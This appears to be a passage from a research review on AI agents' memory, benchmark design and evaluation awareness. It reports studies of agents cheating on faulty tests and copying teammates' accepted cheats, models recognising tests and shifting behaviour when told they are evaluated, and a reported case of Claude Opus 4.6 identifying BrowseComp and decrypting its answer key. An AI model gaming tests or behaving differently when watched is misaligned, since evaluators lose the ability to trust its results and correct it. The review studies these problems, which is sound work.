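The fourth column shows results for the best of four methods of choosing which attempts to keep. This method saved one successful attempt per task until the space ran out. In the last column, the researchers also trained the model with GRPO after each round of attempts. The extra 2.2 points could be chance, but training raised the average with all four methods. Training without past attempts in context reached only 37.0%.

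The agent seems to have carried over knowledge of its surroundings. With past attempts in context, it soon almost stopped looking up how the simulated apps worked. It also searched less of xarray's code and surveyed fewer rooms in the laboratory. In one attempt, it examined the room containing the substance, then the kitchen, where it picked up the thermometer. An agent without memory surveyed three rooms, then one of them four more times.

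The agent also skipped checks that each new task still required. In the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query to inspect the data or test its solution. When the researchers added training, these queries became less common at first but later recovered, while the agent continued to save time on familiar lookups elsewhere. This makes sense because the apps' instructions stay the same from task to task, so the agent can rely on its memory of them, but it still has to check each new answer.

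### Memory in ordinary benchmarks and the order of experience

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turned ten existing datasets into streams of tasks and compared more than ten kinds of memory. In the simplest retrieval method, the agent stores each task with its answer and whether the answer was correct, then looks up the most similar cases before each new task. On single-step tasks, this raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score from 0.54 to 0.59. Some of the more complex methods did worse than no memory, the lowest scoring 0.48.

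The largest gain among the question sets was on GPQA, where the score rose from 0.55 to 0.70. Its science questions are separate and share no environment, so it is less obvious what carried over. Related questions may have reminded the model of useful facts or methods. But stored questions with known answers also work like a few-shot prompt that the agent builds for itself, and could reveal regularities in how the test was made, such as one option letter being correct more often than the others. Reshuffling the options for every question would rule out position as an explanation.

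The order in which an agent gathers experience can also affect how useful its memory is. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LifeMem*, built a memory that groups past attempts by the procedure they followed and writes a short piece of advice for each group. They filled it with attempts from ten environments, in three different orders, then tested the agent on separate tasks:

| Order of experience | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
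|---|---|---|
| Similar tasks together | 44.1 | 48.0 |
| Random | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| Random, but stored in batches of five from the same kind of task | 41.6 | 46.7 |
| No memory | 28.8 | 41.1 |

GPT-4o-mini scored 4.5 points higher when similar tasks were grouped together than when tasks came in random order, and DeepSeek scored 3.7 points higher. Storing random tasks in small batches recovered 45% of the difference for GPT-4o-mini and 65% for DeepSeek. The order probably matters because the memory assigns each attempt to a group as it arrives, and the groups are easier to form when several similar attempts come in a row.

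The order of experience reveals nothing about the test answers, so this isn't a shortcut in the test. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of grouping, because the grouped tasks also generally went from easier to harder. Still, shuffling a stream to remove a regularity may also make the memory worse, so a lower score after shuffling doesn't prove that the agent was exploiting the order.

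### Knowledge of a workplace or an accident of the test

Mirtaheri and colleagues treat the structure that tasks share as something an agent should learn. A coding agent may work on the same project for months and should become familiar with it, so a test that erases its memory after every task would underestimate how useful it is.

But an earlier task can also contain the answer to a later one. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, examine this problem in agents that enter machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. Many of these agents use lessons from other competitions. The second AI Mathematical Olympiad competition built on the first, and one of its gold-medal entries reused code from the first competition's winner. An agent that studies the second competition and then attempts the first may already have seen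 part of the winning solution to the first.

Jin and colleagues don't object to agents that accumulate experience, since people do this too. Their rule is that if one task influenced another, an agent must not attempt the influenced task first. They report that concerns about such practices are one reason MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 Kaggle competitions, has paused new submissions to its leaderboard.

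To apply the rule, they chose one competition from each of 12 fields as a test, and drew advice only from the winning human entries in 148 other competitions that the test competitions could not have influenced. This advice more than doubled an agent's average normalized score and improved its result in all 12 test competitions. Lessons from related tasks can therefore help a lot even when they don't contain the answer.

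The xarray stream does not meet this standard. Its tasks come from SWE-bench, where the code for a newer bug already contains the fixes for older ones. In one of the five random orders, the agent worked on change number 4966 to the project before the last task, number 4094, so the newer code should have included the last task's solution. The two changes affect different parts of xarray, so the agent may never have opened the relevant file, but running the tasks in chronological order would prevent it from seeing the solution early.

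The rule doesn't cover accidents in how a test was made. One of the database tasks asked the agent to count loans in two groups. The prompt did not specify the order of the rows, but the grader accepted only one. All 16 attempts in the example failed, whether or not the agent had memory. An agent that learned what the grader accepts from such failures would score higher without knowing any more about the database.

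A tester could separate these explanations by freezing the agent's memory after the stream and giving it new tasks, some from the same setting and some from a different one. The comparison is more informative if the tester also varies the template, meaning the wording, files and grader that the original tasks share. The gain in each case is the difference from the same agent with an empty memory:

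| New tasks | What could explain a gain |
|---|---|
| Same setting, same template | Knowledge of the setting, quirks of the test, or general skill |
| Same setting, new template | Knowledge of the setting or general skill |
| Different setting, same template | Quirks of the test or general skill |
| Different setting, new template | General skill |

An agent has learned about the original workplace if its gain persists with a new template but not in a new setting. If the gain disappears with a new template, the agent was probably using an incidental feature of the test.

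Qiu and colleagues tried a partial version of this check. They first gave agents a new kind of task in a familiar setting, verifying claims with the same Wikipedia tools as in their earlier experience. Memory raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.40 to 0.49. They then tested a new setting, an airline's customer service, after agents had experience with a shop's. The score rose from 0.32 to 0.38, a difference of only three of the 50 airline tasks, so the evidence for general skill is weak. Two methods that used other kinds of memory lowered the airline score to 0.26.

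### Cheating that spreads through context

Memory can also carry over a way to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems in which one test expected a wrong value. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by tailoring its code to it.

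Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of each member's previous code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those agents were not assigned at random to see a cheat, and some problems may simply have been easier to cheat on. Later experiments avoided this by planting the record. The table combines results from several of them, all with GPT-5.6 Luna:

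| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| The statement and one accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The statement about acceptance accounts for a large part of the rise from 7% to 96%, but the accepted cheat still more than doubled the rate among agents that had read the statement.

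Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop later agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats went on to cheat. In another experiment, most agents copied a cheat even though the record marked it as rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

Agents probably copy an accepted cheat because it suggests that the team tolerates cheating and because it shows them how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Seeing the method seems to matter on its own, since the cheating rate among lone agents rose from 7% to 20% when they were shown a cheat with no author or label. Agents can still see the method after a cheat is rejected, even though the rejection removes the apparent permission.

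The results also apply to an agent that learns from its own history. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent attempted the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A full history may therefore pass on cheating more readily than notes do.

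GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time when it could see one accepted cheat, instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

How far cheating spread also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before any cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one.

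### Telling a test from real use

An agent that can recognize a benchmark from its format doesn't have to learn the benchmark's structure during the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each one came from a test. They report the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.50 for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

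Needham and colleagues had found scores of up to 0.83 in 2025, and up to 0.95 for agents' transcripts. The two studies used different transcripts, so the overall figures don't measure progress over time. Both asked models directly, which shows what models can detect but not how often they consider the question unprompted.

Whether a model identifies a transcript as a test also depends on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked where transcripts from a small version of SWE-bench came from, GPT-5.4 identified most of them as tests. It almost never did so when they asked whether the aim was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. The models also relied on different features. On realistic office tasks that contained signs of a test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated those signs as decisive, while GPT-5.4 relied more on how realistic the task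 was.

Layout can be a strong cue that a prompt is a test. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chats. When a language model rewrote the chats in a benchmark layout, such as a question with four options, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. When test items were written as conversation, it classified none of them as tests. Giving the chats a formal, academic tone had almost no effect.

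The probe could learn a different distinction when layout was no longer a reliable cue. After training on tests and chats in both layouts, it labelled only 7.2% of the rewritten chats as tests and correctly labelled all the conversational test items. The model may therefore represent more than layout. But all the conversational test items came from one dataset, so the new probe may have learned to recognize that dataset instead.

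*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) concluded from a similar probe that models may easily identify tests of deception as artificial. But Devbunova's probes classified every prompt from two collections of harmful requests as real use. The studies used different models and prompts, and a harmful request can look like one from a real user if it lacks a benchmark's layout.

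Models may also recognize tests without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found an internal signal that separated tests from chats in six open models. On an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that the model knew it was being tested, and the strength of the signal barely helped predict which responses would give one. Devbunova's criticism also applies here, because the signal might partly reflect format.

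Some frontier models mention tests far more often. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of mentioning tests rose from 20% to 80% during training. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Changes in behaviour and the BrowseComp case

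Recognising a test matters most if it changes what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) measured this by adding short notes to otherwise identical prompts in six languages. Compared with a note describing ordinary use, a note announcing a scored safety evaluation shifted the behaviour of four models by an average of 13.8 points on harmful requests and 3.9 on harmless ones. A note saying that responses were logged to improve the service shifted it by only 2.5 and 0.4 points. The models therefore seem to respond much more to being told they are being tested than to being told they are being monitored. But the effect may be weaker when a model has to infer from the format that it is being tested.

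In March 2026, Anthropic published an account of Claude Opus 4.6 taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, reports that the model detected that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the answer key. Ofria's organisms also recognised a test and changed their behaviour, but they could only adapt over generations.

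Such cases seem to have had little effect on Anthropic's overall scores. After improving its checks, the company found 11 more unintended solutions of various kinds in the results of a team of Opus 4.6 agents. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still answered eight correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 such solutions in the results of a team of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, and five answers remained correct.

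Other web agents have gained more from finding benchmark material. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) found that five agents searched for such material and reached pages closely matching the question in 2.1% to 11.2% of runs, depending on the agent. Blocking the material lowered the score of the agent with the highest rate, Agents-A1, from 63.4% to 58.3%. Some searches named BrowseComp, which suggests that the agent had recognised the benchmark, but an agent can also find a leaked answer by searching for the question's content.

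Blocking web pages doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Without search, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the model's broad knowledge, but contamination could produce the same result.

### Why shuffling doesn't hide a recognizable format

Shuffling a benchmark changes the order of its items but leaves each item's layout, wording and tools the same. Shuffling the options within a question still leaves four short options labelled A to D. A model that can recognise the format from a single item can therefore still recognise it after shuffling.

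An agent can recognise tests more easily if it remembers earlier tasks. Suppose that 1% of an agent's tasks come from tests, tests arrive in batches, and a certain layout is ten times as common in tests as in real use. After one task with this layout, the odds that it is a test are 10 to 99, or about 9%. If the next two tasks also have the layout, and each counts as separate evidence, the odds become 1,000 to 99, or about 91%. The order in which the agent combines this evidence doesn't affect the result.

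Testers have therefore tried to make test items look more like real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, used records of the institute's staff working with a coding agent. It ran both real tasks and test scenarios in a standard test environment and a more realistic one. This was meant to separate a model's suspicion of being tested that comes from the task from suspicion that comes from the surroundings, which is easier to fix. According to the study, some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models.

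Another approach is to take a real conversation, delete the model's last reply, and have the model being tested write a new one. This keeps the user's natural wording. But Li and colleagues found that the rest of the conversation still carried traces of the model that wrote the original replies. Claude's conversations looked more like real use to every model they tested, and the difference remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family, which is difficult before a new model's release.

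Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition of tests by changing its internal activations. Devbunova describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when tested, then suppressed that behaviour by removing one pattern from its activations. This is harder when a model has learned to recognise tests on its own, because nobody knows in advance which pattern to remove. A probe that seems to detect the pattern may be detecting only the layout of a multiple-choice question.
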